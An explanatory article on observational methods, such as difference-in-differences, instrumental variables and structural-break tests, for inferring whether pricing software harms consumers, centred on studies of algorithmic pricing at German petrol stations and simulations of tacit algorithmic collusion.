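# Observational methods for detecting that a deployed optimizing system harms the public

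## Deployed optimizing systems and how harm from them is inferred

A deployed optimizing system is software in real use that chooses actions, such as prices or job offers, to raise a measured objective. Petrol stations in Germany use such software to set pump prices. It takes in costs, sales and competitors' prices and searches for the price that earns the most. RealPage, an American company, supplies landlords with software that recommends apartment rents. Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber use software to set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for each trip.

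The firms that own these systems seldom publish how they work. To find out whether a system harms customers, an outsider would ideally give the software to some sellers at random, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Outsiders can almost never run such an experiment, but they do have records such as posted prices, rents, occupancy figures and drivers' pay statements. Observational methods infer a system's effect from these records when the researcher had no say in who used it or when.

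A system can do what its owner wants and still leave the public worse off. Suppose a fuel station that uses pricing software sells 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents a litre (the retail price minus the wholesale cost), earning €80. The software then raises the price by 3 cents, and sales fall to 850 litres, but the station now earns €93.50. The motorists who still fill up there pay €25.50 a day more for the same fuel, and the rest drive further or go without. The software is working as designed, but its objective includes the owner's profit and leaves out the buyers' loss. A rival across the road normally limits such increases by keeping its own price down and taking the customers. This competition weakens if the rival also uses pricing software, and that software has learned to match a high price because doing so earns more than undercutting it.

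Optimization can also help the public. A system may cut prices in quiet hours or fill a flat that would have stood empty, and Clark and Ershov (2023) acknowledge in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that algorithms let firms use more information and set prices more efficiently. Deciding whether a given system does harm therefore requires evidence on three questions that are easy to confuse.

Inferring harm from a deployed optimizing system involves three questions. The first is whether the system changed outcomes. Margins may rise after a station adopts pricing software because demand picked up that summer. The second is whether the public lost by the change. A higher margin is a strong hint of loss for fuel, because the product is the same however it is priced, but a weaker one for rides, where a higher fare may buy a shorter wait. The third is how the system produced the change. Margins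 could rise because stations using the software have stopped competing with their rivals or, as Clark and Ershov note, because the software is better at price discrimination, which means charging more to buyers who will accept higher prices. A study can answer the causal question without identifying the mechanism, but a regulator needs both answers to choose a remedy.

### What simulations can and cannot settle

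Much of the worry about pricing software comes from computer experiments. In the best known, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two sellers with identical costs repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. The algorithm kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given both sellers' prices in the previous period. The table had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices. After each period, the algorithm updated one entry using the profit it had just earned. It picked prices at random at first, then increasingly often picked the one with the highest estimated profit. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

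The researchers measured the result with a normalized profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means the sellers earn what they would if each simply set its best price against the other's in a one-off contest, and 100% means they earn as much as a monopolist would. Across the learning settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the gain ranged from 70 to 90%. The algorithms had learned to respond to a price cut with a period of low prices and then a gradual return to high ones, which made cutting unprofitable. When the researchers made the algorithms give little weight to future profit, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high, and not just the algorithms' failure to find the competitive price.

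Schildknecht (2026) replicated the finding in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translating the original Fortran code into Python and obtaining the same gains of 70 to 90% and the same price wars. The replication makes a programming error an unlikely explanation, but it adds no evidence about real markets because both programs simulate the same market.

That market differs considerably from a real one, most obviously in how long learning would take. At the midpoint of their settings, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that German fuel prices change about once an hour, and at that rate 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Using a more modern learning algorithm in the same kind of market, Frick cut the horizon to about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years, with punishments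 that made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Calvano and colleagues observe that prices start to climb long before learning ends, and that firms could train their software in advance. But when they paired trained algorithms with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level.

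Others doubt that the set-up resembles anything a firm would do. In the experiments, both sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that so much synchronization would itself suggest a cartel agreement. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. The outcome can also vary from run to run. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) simulated two sellers who ignore each other's prices when they estimate demand. With identical settings, one run ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and a third in between.

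The simulations show that software can sustain high prices with no agreement between its owners. They also suggest what to look for in real markets, such as margins that rise slowly over many months and price cuts that rivals match at once. More simulations cannot show whether this has happened at a particular set of petrol stations, because that depends on which software the stations run, how often managers override it and how many rivals are nearby.

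### The counterfactual and difference-in-differences

To work out from records what the software did to a station's margin, a researcher needs to know the margin that the same station would have earned in the same months without it. This is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or firms without the system. Nobody can observe it, so every observational design uses a stand-in for it, and the quality of the stand-in largely determines how far to trust the result.

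The most common design is difference-in-differences, which takes the change among adopters (the firms, stations or buildings that began to use the system) minus the change among non-adopters over the same period. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the idea to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. As a formula:

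effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Here are invented average margins for two groups of petrol stations, in cents per litre.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 8.2 | 10.9 | +2.7 |
| Non-adopters | 7.6 | 8.5 | +0.9 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 2.4 | **+1.8** |

Adopters' margins rose by 2.7 cents between the two periods, but that increase includes whatever raised margins everywhere. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the later period alone gives 2.4 cents, but adopters were already 0.6 cents ahead before they had the software. Difference-in-differences removes both errors and gives 1.8 cents. This assumes that adopters' margins would have risen from 8.2 to 9.1 cents without the software, and compares that with the 10.9 cents they actually reached.

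The supposition has a name, parallel trends: without adoption, adopters and non-adopters would have changed by the same amount. Write Y(0) for the margin a station would have without the software, and E for an average over the group. The assumption is then

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before, among adopters] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before, among non-adopters]

The two groups may start at different levels. They may not be on different paths.

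The table would be the same if the software did nothing and the adopters' margins would have risen by 2.7 cents anyway because traffic was growing on their roads. The formula would still give 1.8 cents, but the true effect would be zero. The error always equals the difference between the changes the two groups would have had without the software, here 2.7 minus 0.9 cents. If the adopters were instead struggling stations whose margins would have stayed flat without the software, the true effect would be 2.7 cents and the formula would understate it.

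No data can prove the assumption, because its left-hand side concerns something that never happened. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before adoption. This check is useful, and sometimes the groups fail it badly. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, re-examined the effect of minimum-wage increases on teenage employment in American counties. The estimate for 2007, the year of the increases, was a fall of 2.77%, but the same calculation gave a larger fall, 3.9%, for 2006, before those increases took place. Passing the check is reassuring but doesn't prove the assumption, because two groups can move together for years and then diverge just when one of them adopts.

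Real sellers also adopt at different dates, which economists call staggered adoption. Baker and colleagues advise estimating many two-by-two comparisons like the one above and averaging them. The single regression that was long standard can give misleading estimates when effects vary, and even the wrong sign.

### Selection, instruments and interference

When parallel trends fail, the usual reason is selection into adoption. Sellers choose when to buy software, and they may buy it because they expect something to change. An omitted factor causes bias only if it predicts both who adopts and how outcomes would have moved without adoption. Wang and colleagues express the bias as the product of the strengths of these two relationships, the correlation between them and a scaling term, so a small value for any one reduces the bias. In their example, the counties that raised wages differed substantially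 from the others in population, education and poverty, but those differences explained only about 1.4% of the variation in trends among the comparison counties. Adjusting for them moved the estimate by less than one percentage point.

An instrumental variable, which shifts adoption but affects the outcome only through adoption, offers a way around selection. Suppose 60% of stations adopt the software under fuel brands that promote it and 10% under brands that do not, and margins rise by 0.9 cents more at the promoting brands. If promotion matters only because it leads to adoption, the 50-point difference in adoption produced the 0.9 cents, so adoption raises margins by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 cents. The German fuel study that Clark and Ershov describe uses brands in much this way. The weak point is the assumption that only adoption makes margins rise more at the promoting brands. A brand that promotes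 the software may also renovate its shops or change its pricing policy in the same year, and the estimate would wrongly include the effects of those changes.

Interference is an effect of one unit's adoption on the outcomes of other units, including the comparison group. It is almost unavoidable with pricing software, because a station that raises its price makes it easier for its neighbour to do the same. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, identifies two consequences: the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without the software, and each adopter's change combines the effects of its own software and that of nearby adopters. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove that, even with suitable parallel trends, the method then recovers only the total effect on adopters minus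 the spillover onto non-adopters. The 1.8 cents in the table could therefore be 1.8 minus zero, or it could be 2.7 minus 0.9, in which case the software caused the whole rise in both groups. An estimate of zero could mean no harm or equal harm to everyone. This ambiguity is a problem for detecting collusion, where the suspected harm spreads from one seller to the next.

Researchers have responded with designs that estimate the missing outcome from different sources, and some of these designs do not need a group of non-adopters.

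| Design | Comparison it relies on |
|---|---|
| Adoption timing, dates hidden (fuel) | Stations whose pricing behaviour shifts abruptly, against stations where it does not |
| Market structure (fuel) | Adopters with rivals nearby, against adopters with none |
| Adoption timing, dates known (rents) | Buildings that have adopted, against buildings that have not |
| Conduct test (rents) | Observed rents, against the rents that own-profit and joint-profit maximization each predict |
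| Withdrawal | Outcomes with the system running, against outcomes after a ban, settlement or outage |
| Audit study (rides) | Fares for matched requests that differ in one controlled respect |
| Drivers' own records (rides) | Drivers' pay before a change in the platform's system, against pay after it |
| Statistical audit of one seller | Profit at the prices the seller used, against profit at the best fixed alternatives |

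## Dating hidden adoption: pricing software at German fuel stations

Clark and Ershov, with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu, conducted the first large study of how pricing software affected a real market, using data from German petrol stations. The *Journal of Political Economy* published it in 2024. They had prices for every station in the country but no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they inferred each station's adoption date from changes in how it set prices. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes this dating step separately. In the main study, they then used these dates to estimate how much adoption raised margins.

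### Complete prices, no customer list

In August 2013 the German authorities began requiring petrol stations to report every price change within a minute to a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. The unit passes the prices to comparison websites, phone apps and car navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap fuel nearby. The authorities were worried about tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Assad and colleagues point out in a January 2021 draft that the same feed could make tacit collusion easier, because it lets software match a rival's price cut almost at once.

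The draft covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. For each station, the researchers averaged the weekday price of Super E5, the most widely sold petrol, between 7am and 9pm. They subtracted taxes and the wholesale price at the nearest of eight refinery and storage areas, which left an average margin of 8.3 cents a litre. The records contain no sales figures, so the study can show whether margins rose but not how much less fuel drivers bought or how much more the stations earned.

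Software suppliers keep their customer lists private and fuel retailers seldom discuss their pricing technology, so the researchers had to date the software's arrival from advertisements and the trade press. One magazine, *Tankstop*, reported in December 2017 that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, had been available to German stations since that summer. But a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. Another supplier, Kalibrate, had contracts with the brands Orlen and Tamoil/HEM, so German stations may well have used software of this kind even if a2i did not sell it to them. Harrington (2024) nonetheless writes that a2i's software "was widely adopted in Germany" before turning to the study's results. Price data cannot confirm this, because they can show that a station's behaviour changed but not whether it bought software or which product it chose.

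### How the break test works

The researchers looked for a structural break, a date at which the statistical behaviour of a series changes. They chose aspects of pricing that the software ought to affect, and called them markers. The January 2021 draft uses three markers. The number of price changes a day should rise, because software can react to small shifts in demand. Response time should fall. It is measured as the number of minutes between a price change by the nearest rival within a kilometre and the station's own next change. The average size of a price change could rise or fall.

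For each station and marker, the researchers ran a Quandt likelihood ratio test, a method for finding a break when its date is unknown. The test goes through the weeks one at a time. For each candidate week τ, it fits the regression

y_t = α + βD_t(τ) + γX_t + ε_t

Here y_t is the marker in week t, and D_t(τ) is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on. X_t is the price of crude oil, which can change pricing behaviour independently of the software, and ε_t is the error term. The coefficient β measures how far the marker jumped at week τ. An F-statistic measures how much better the regression fits with the jump than without it, and the week with the highest F-statistic is the best candidate for a break.

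Here is an invented series for one station, leaving out the oil price.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes per day | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| F-statistic for a break in that week | – | – | 4.8 | 4.6 | 10.4 | **45.0** | 10.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 | – |

The average over all ten weeks is 7.5 changes a day, and the squared errors around it add up to 26.5. Splitting the series at week 6 gives an average of 6 before and 9 after, and the squared errors fall to 4. The F-statistic divides this improvement by the remaining error per degree of freedom, of which there are eight (ten weeks minus two averages):

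F = (26.5 − 4) ÷ (4 ÷ 8) = 45

No other week's F-statistic comes close. The weeks at either end have no F-statistic because a split there would leave too few observations on one side. The researchers excluded the first and last 15% of weeks in the real data for the same reason. For a single date chosen in advance, an F-statistic above about 3.8 is significant at the 5% level in a long series. The highest of many F-statistics will often exceed 3.8 by chance, so the researchers needed a stricter threshold of 8.68.

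A break in one marker could have many causes, such as a new manager. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if the best candidate weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. If the invented station's response time has its highest F-statistic in week 8, its two breaks are two weeks apart. The station then counts as an adopter, and its adoption date is the midpoint, week 7. If its response time had changed six months later, it would count as a non-adopter, however large the two breaks were.

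This four-week rule excludes far more stations than the significance test, which almost every station passes. The researchers could test the number of price changes at 13,022 stations, and 12,919 of them had a significant break. On average, these stations went from 6.2 changes a day to 9.1. Applying the four-week rule left 3,323 stations classed as adopters. More than half of their adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017, around when the software arrived, according to *Tankstop*. This timing is the main evidence that the breaks are related to software.

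Some of the 3,323 are probably coincidences. If a station's breaks in two markers were unrelated and equally likely to fall in any of the test's roughly 110 candidate weeks, they would be four weeks or less apart about 8% of the time. Up to 11,603 stations had significant breaks in both the number and the size of their price changes, so chance would put the two breaks that close together at roughly 900 stations. The researchers found 2,465 such stations, far more than chance predicts, but about a third of them could still be coincidences.

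### From adoption dates to an effect on margins

With the dates in hand, the researchers estimated a regression for the margin of station i in month t:

margin_it = a_i + m_t + βD_it + controls + error

D_it is 1 once the station has adopted the software and 0 otherwise. The term a_i removes lasting differences between stations, and m_t removes effects common to all stations in a given month. This is difference-in-differences extended to many adoption dates, with controls for local population, employment, weather and the number of competitors. The estimate of β was zero.

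The researchers attribute this result to selection. In 2016, the stations that would later count as adopters were in more densely populated areas than the others and faced slightly more competition. If margins at such stations were already falling, the decline could cancel out an increase caused by the software. But selection could also work the other way. In the draft's own example, better-managed stations may be more likely to adopt. Their margins would probably grow faster than other stations' even without the software, which would make it look more profitable than it is.

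To correct for selection, the researchers used an instrumental variable. For each station and month, it is the share of the *other* stations in the same brand that the break test had classed as adopters by then. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters can encourage adoption by training staff, providing technical support and paying part of the cost, though individual owners still decide when to invest. When Mobil introduced contactless payment in America in 1997, for example, owners had to install pumps costing up to $17,000 each and received a $1,000 rebate. In Germany, none of the five largest brands had more than 40% of its stations classed as adopters by the end of 2018.

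The first stage of the estimation predicts each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that have adopted, and the second relates margins to that prediction. In effect, this compares brands that adopted quickly with brands that adopted slowly.

The brand's share predicts adoption, with each additional 10 percentage points raising a station's probability of adopting by about 6.5 points. The result is valid only if the share is also unrelated to changes in local conditions that would have moved a station's margin anyway. That is harder to verify, but the researchers found that, after allowing for brand size, brands with high adoption did not have stations in systematically different places. No test can establish that the share affects a station's margin only through that station's own adoption, and most doubts about the study concern this assumption.

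Using this instrument, Assad and colleagues estimated in the January 2021 draft that adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%, with a standard error of 0.2 cents. Average pump prices rose by 0.6 cents, which adds 30 cents to the cost of a 50-litre tank. Prices rose most, by 1.1 cents, on a station's cheapest days and did not change on its most expensive days. According to Clark and Ershov, the average increase in margins is about 15% in the published version, in line with the gains software developers advertise. The effect was much stronger at stations with rivals nearby.

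Because the simple comparison found no effect, the conclusion depends heavily on the instrument. The two estimates may also describe different stations, since the instrument measures the effect at stations that adopted the software because their brand encouraged it. The software may have had a larger effect there than at stations that bought it on their own initiative.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden adoption because the experimenter can see who adopts. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm trained in simulations much like those of Calvano and colleagues. Between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the treatment and the stage of the experiment, but there was only limited evidence that the algorithm promoted collusion when people were free to choose it. The market and the algorithm differed from those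 in Germany, so the experiment doesn't test the German result, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that software which colludes in simulations will also collude when sellers decide for themselves whether to use it.

### How the result changed between versions

The researchers revised the classification several times, and the estimated effect moved with each revision.

| Version | Markers | Maximum gap between breaks | Stations classed as adopters | Average rise in margins |
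|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 draft | 3 | 8 weeks | about 30% | 12% |
| January 2021 draft | 3 | 4 weeks | 21% | 9% |
| Published version | 4 | 4 weeks | about 20% | about 15% |

The introduction to the January 2021 draft puts the share of adopters at about 30%, but the draft counts 3,323 adopters among 16,027 stations, or 21%. The higher figure matches the one Clark, Ershov and their co-authors reported in July 2020 using the looser eight-week rule. A 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors also reports an average effect of 9%.

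Margins rose in every version, but by different amounts. The table can't show how much of the difference comes from the classification, because the researchers changed other things at the same time. In the July 2020 draft, they used a different petrol, Super E10, and measured margins over the price of crude oil instead of wholesale petrol. The estimate in that draft was 1.5 cents a litre, almost twice the 0.8 cents of January 2021, but the percentages are closer because the margin over crude oil is larger. Between the January 2021 draft and the published version, the estimated effect grew by two-thirds while the share of adopters barely changed. The two classifications may still have picked out different stations.

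The results for one marker, the average size of a price change, were especially inconsistent. In July 2020 the researchers expected software to make price changes smaller, and the average change did shrink after a break, from 4.1 to 3.7 cents. In January 2021, using Super E5, they found that it grew from 2.7 to 2.9 cents, and they described the expected effect as ambiguous. The published version replaces this marker with two others, which measure how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil price shocks and to local weather. Both are closer to what suppliers claim the software does, and researchers can measure them even at a station with no rival nearby.

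### What misclassified stations do to the estimate

The break test misses stations that adopted the software before 2016, because their behaviour shows no break, and it can also misclassify other pricing changes as adoption. Assad and colleagues argue that missed adopters pull the estimate towards zero, which would make their figures a lower bound on the true effect.

This is correct for a direct comparison of adopters with non-adopters, because missed adopters raise the average in the comparison group. It does not generally hold for instrumental-variable estimates. In the previous section's invented example, 60% of stations adopted the software if their brand promoted it and 10% if it did not, and a 0.9-cent gap in margins gave the true effect of 1.8 cents. Now suppose the break test misses half the adopters in both groups. The researcher sees adoption rates of 30% and 5%, a gap of 25 points,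 and calculates an effect of 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6 cents. This is double the true effect because the researcher attributes the same difference in margins to half as many stations.

False alarms also raise the estimate. If the test catches every adopter but also flags 10% of the non-adopters, the recorded rates become 64% and 19%, and the estimate rises to 2.0 cents. These calculations assume that errors are equally common at both kinds of brand. If so, the German estimates could be too high and are not necessarily a lower bound.

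The researchers checked for one kind of false alarm. A station without software might change its prices more often because a rival with software does, and the test would class both as adopters. If this were common, adopters would usually come in pairs. But among nearly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations, 390 had only one station that ever counted as an adopter, and the second station followed the first in only 69. In about 30 more, both stations appeared to adopt in the same month, and leaving those postcodes out made little difference to the results.

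The estimate is also probably less precise than its reported uncertainty of 0.2 cents implies. The instrument varies by brand, and the five largest brands account for 43% of stations. But the standard errors in the January 2021 draft assume that stations in different postcodes are independent, even when they share a brand. If a decision at one headquarters moves margins at hundreds of stations, those changes should count as a single event.

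### Software or a new pricing policy?

The adoption dates and the margins come from the same price records. This does not automatically link them, since the markers describe the pattern of price changes and the margin depends on the price level. But something other than software could change both. The previous section noted that a brand may change its pricing policy in the year it promotes software, but here the brand need not buy any software. If it decides to adjust prices more often and aim for higher margins, the break test will class many of its stations as adopters and the brand's share will rise.

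There are signs of this in the German data. In 2015 Shell promised its loyalty-card holders that each of its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Shell and Aral, the two dominant brands, later began to raise prices around midday, and smaller brands followed. Among stations whose price-change size and response time both broke in mid-2016, a year before the software supposedly arrived, about 67% belonged to Shell or Aral. The researchers accept that the price-matching policy may be the reason, but the test would still count these stations as adopters.

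New regulation could distort the test's results in a similar way. Siemroth (2026) analyses a proposal by the German economics ministry in March 2026 to let stations raise their prices only once a day. Such a rule would alter the number of price changes across the whole market at once, whatever software the stations used.

The researchers repeated the analysis with different samples and definitions to see whether such problems could explain their result. The table gives the estimates from the January 2021 draft, all for stations with at least one rival in their postcode.

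| Version of the analysis | Rise in margin (cents per litre) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.9 |
| Excluding postcodes with a Shell station | 0.9 |
| Excluding Aral stations | 0.6 |
| Excluding data from 2016 | 1.9 |
| Only stations present in every month | 0.8 |
| Ignoring response time as a marker | 0.5 |
| Breaks no more than two weeks apart | 0.9 |
| Breaks in both petrol and diesel | 0.9 |

Every estimate is positive, and Shell's price matching does not explain the result. The size of the effect is less certain, with estimates from 0.5 to 1.9 cents. The researchers attribute the highest figure to the time that margins take to rise after adoption. If they are right, the effect changes over time, and Baker and colleagues warn that a single regression covering many adoption dates can mislead in that case. The check on diesel is also weaker than it looks. The researchers reason that because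 demand for diesel differs from demand for petrol, simultaneous breaks in both point to new software, but a new pricing policy at headquarters could also cover both fuels.

Two further checks replace the instrument. One uses the speed and reliability of local broadband, because the software runs online and is less useful to a station with a poor connection. Broadband does not depend on a brand's pricing policy, so it addresses the main objection. It also points to higher margins, but the estimate is 5.1 cents a litre, more than six times the 0.8 cents from the brand instrument. The standard error is 1.7 cents, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 8.4 cents and excludes the original estimate. Assad and colleagues note that broadband shifts adoption much less than brand membership does, and estimates from weak instruments are often erratic. Better broadband may also coincide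 with other local changes that affect margins. The check supports the direction of the effect but adds to the doubt about its size.

The other check is a placebo test, in which the researchers replaced the share of adopters in a station's own brand with the share in another brand from the same area, which should not influence the station's decision. As expected, the placebo did not predict adoption, so the main instrument is not just picking up a general upward trend. The researchers also report that the placebo had no significant effect on margins, but the estimate was minus 55 cents a litre with a standard error of 331 cents, so this part of the test would have missed even an enormous effect.

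A record of who bought the software, and when, would settle much of this. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of fuel-pricing software, mainly to learn whether competing stations use the same product. The census would also let researchers check the break test against real adoption dates and count its errors. Even a few hundred dates would help. Researchers studying apartment rents have since collected software adoption dates by hand.

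## Comparing sellers that have rivals with sellers that have none

Pricing software could raise a station's margin by forecasting demand and tracking wholesale costs better than a manager does, or by weakening competition between neighbouring stations. Assad and colleagues tried to tell these apart by comparing stations that have rivals with stations that have none. Better forecasting should raise margins at both kinds of station, while weaker competition should raise them only at stations with rivals.

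### The logic of the comparison

The idea is to make a difference-in-differences estimate for each kind of station and subtract one from the other:

competition effect = (estimate for stations with rivals) − (estimate for stations without rivals)

Economists call this a triple difference. The table below shows invented changes in margins, in cents per litre. The top row repeats the earlier example in which adoption appeared to raise margins by 1.8 cents.

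| | Adopters' change | Non-adopters' change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations with rivals | +2.7 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Stations without rivals | +1.3 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Difference | | | **+1.2** |

A station without rivals gains 0.6 cents from the software, presumably because it forecasts better. If forecasting is worth the same to a station with rivals, the remaining 1.2 cents of that station's gain come from weaker competition.

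The subtraction also removes some of the selection bias. Suppose adopters with rivals and adopters without them were both on busier roads, and their margins would have grown by 0.6 cents more than other stations' even without the software. The true effects are then 1.2 cents and zero, but their difference is still 1.2 cents. The bias cancels only if it is equal for both groups. If traffic growth raises margins more where there are rivals, some of the 1.2 cents is still bias.

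A station with rivals may also gain more from good forecasts, because it has to predict their prices as well as how many drivers will pass. That would make the effect of competition look too large. The definition of a rival could produce the opposite error. In the German study, a station counts as having no rivals if it is the only one in its postcode, but there may be another just across the boundary. A station with such a neighbour could also benefit from weaker competition, and the comparison would then understate the effect.

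### Stations with and without a rival in Germany

Assad and colleagues report in the abstract of their published study that adoption raised margins only at stations with rivals. In the January 2021 draft, they apply the brand instrument separately to the two kinds of station. Margins rose by 0.9 cents a litre, or 11%, at stations with a rival in their postcode (standard error 0.2 cents), and by 0.3 cents at stations without one (standard error 0.5 cents).

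The 0.6-cent gap between stations with and without a rival is weak evidence of a real difference. Only about 15% of the monthly observations come from stations without a rival, so the estimate for them is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.3 cents, which includes the 0.9 cents found at the other stations. If the two estimates are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 0.5 cents and could easily be due to chance.

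The break test also treats stations with and without rivals differently. A station with no rival within a kilometre has no response time to measure, so it can qualify as an adopter only through the other two markers. Using only those two markers for every station removes this difference, but it lowers the estimate for stations with rivals to 0.5 cents.

The software also changed pricing at isolated stations. In the draft, their margins rose by 1.3 cents on the days when margins were lowest, and their prices fell by 1.2 cents on the days when prices were highest. Assad and colleagues suggest that these stations had been worse at tracking wholesale prices, and that the software may have stopped them from charging too much on some days. That would have benefited drivers who bought fuel on the most expensive days.

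### Markets where none, some or all stations adopted

A sharper comparison uses only markets with two or three stations, where the researchers could see whether every competitor had adopted. Margins rose only if all the stations in a market adopted. Clark and Ershov put the increase in the published study at almost 40%, relative to markets where no station adopted.

The January 2021 draft covers only postcodes with exactly two stations. Where neither station had adopted, the average margin was 8.4 cents per litre. The table gives the draft's estimates of the change in the market's average margin, in cents per litre, with standard errors in brackets.

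| | Whole period | First 6 months | Months 7 to 12 | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One station adopted | −0.8 (0.8) | 0.0 (0.1) | +0.1 (0.1) | −0.1 (0.3) |
| Both stations adopted | +3.2 (1.2) | +0.6 (0.4) | +1.2 (0.6) | +3.9 (1.8) |

The researchers estimated the whole-period figures separately, using different instruments, so these figures are not averages of the other three. The 3.2-cent increase is 38% of the baseline margin, but the confidence interval runs from about 10% to 66%. Both stations counted as adopters in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes.

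Other versions give lower figures. The 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors reports 28% for two-station markets. In a webinar hosted by the Marketing Science Institute after the study was published (MSI, 2024), Ershov gave 30% for markets with two or three stations. The direction is the same in every version, but "almost 40%" is only a rough estimate.

Better forecasting should help a station whether or not its rival has the same software, so the absence of any change under partial adoption is informative. The market average would also stay the same if the adopter's margin rose and its rival's fell by the same amount. To check this, the researchers looked at the stations that had not adopted and found no significant change in their margins after a rival adopted.

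A laboratory experiment offers one reason why partial adoption of a pricing algorithm might not raise prices. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* keeps its price at the monopoly level when it plays against itself. When participants could decline to use it or override it, some repeatedly undercut the algorithm. By the last round of the experiment, prices were lower than in markets where nobody had an algorithm.

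### Why the unit is the whole market

Averaging over the market also deals with much of the interference between neighbours. Suppose one station in a postcode adopts the software and raises its margin by 2 cents, and its neighbour, which doesn't have the software, raises its own by 1 cent in response. Comparing the two stations gives an effect of only 1 cent. But the average margin in the postcode has risen by 1.5 cents, and comparing the postcode with others where nobody adopted the software recovers that figure.

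To make this comparison, the researchers estimated a regression for the average margin of market m in month t:

margin_mt = a_m + c_t + β₁One_mt + β₂Both_mt + controls + error

One_mt is 1 if exactly one of the two stations has adopted, and Both_mt is 1 if both have. The terms a_m and c_t serve the same purpose as a_i and m_t in the regression for individual stations. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ measure the effects of partial and full adoption relative to no adoption, including any spillover within the postcode.

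Selection remains a problem, so the draft again uses the brands' adoption rates as instruments. The instrument for full adoption is the probability that both stations would have adopted if each did so independently at its brand's average rate. The instrument for partial adoption is the probability that exactly one would have. If 30% of one station's brand and 40% of the other's have adopted, the first is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the second is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46.

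The method assumes that adoption in one postcode does not affect margins in the next. This is much more plausible than assuming that two stations in the same postcode do not affect each other, but drivers cross postcode boundaries. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, defining each market as a one-kilometre circle around a station, and report that the results held. Larger markets would contain more of the spillovers but leave fewer markets to compare.

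### Slow increases and fast responses to price cuts

One of the draft's two kinds of evidence on how margins rose is timing. Assad and colleagues found no increase significant at the 5% level in the first year after both stations adopted the software, and a large one after that. They take this as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned not to compete. If the software had simply been bad at competing, they argue, margins should have been high from the start and perhaps fallen later.

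The estimates fit a gradual rise at least as well as a sudden one after twelve months. They go from 0.6 to 1.2 to 3.9 cents, and the last is so imprecise that it could be below 1 cent. The data end in December 2018, so a market where the second station adopted in July 2017 contributes only about six months of data to the last estimate.

The link to the simulations is also weak. Profits in Calvano and colleagues' experiments barely changed for the first 500,000 periods. The draft equates this to at least a year by assuming that a period lasts a few minutes, but at Frick's rate of one period per hour it would be 57 years. People can also be slow to raise prices, and the draft cites vitamin cartels of the 1990s that took several years to do so. A slow increase therefore suggests learning, but the managers could have been learning rather than the algorithm.

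The other evidence is how stations reacted to each other. When both stations had adopted, the probability that one would follow the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but it did not rise for price increases. A station gains almost nothing from cutting its price when its rival responds that fast.

Part of this result may arise because the study uses response time as one of its markers of adoption. But that marker does not distinguish price cuts from increases, and in the draft, responses to cuts did not change overall when only one station had adopted. The difference between responses to cuts and responses to increases is therefore stronger evidence than their speed.

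The researchers also measured how often the usually more expensive station became the cheaper of the two. This happened on about 10% of days in markets without adopters. The estimated fall after full adoption was 13 percentage points, which cannot be accurate because it is larger than the 10% starting rate, but it is consistent with undercutting becoming rare.

### Higher prices without collusion

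Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that fast automated responses can be enough to produce high prices, even when sellers don't match every price cut in a way that looks like collusion. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily one charged about 10% more for the same products and the weekly ones about 30% more.

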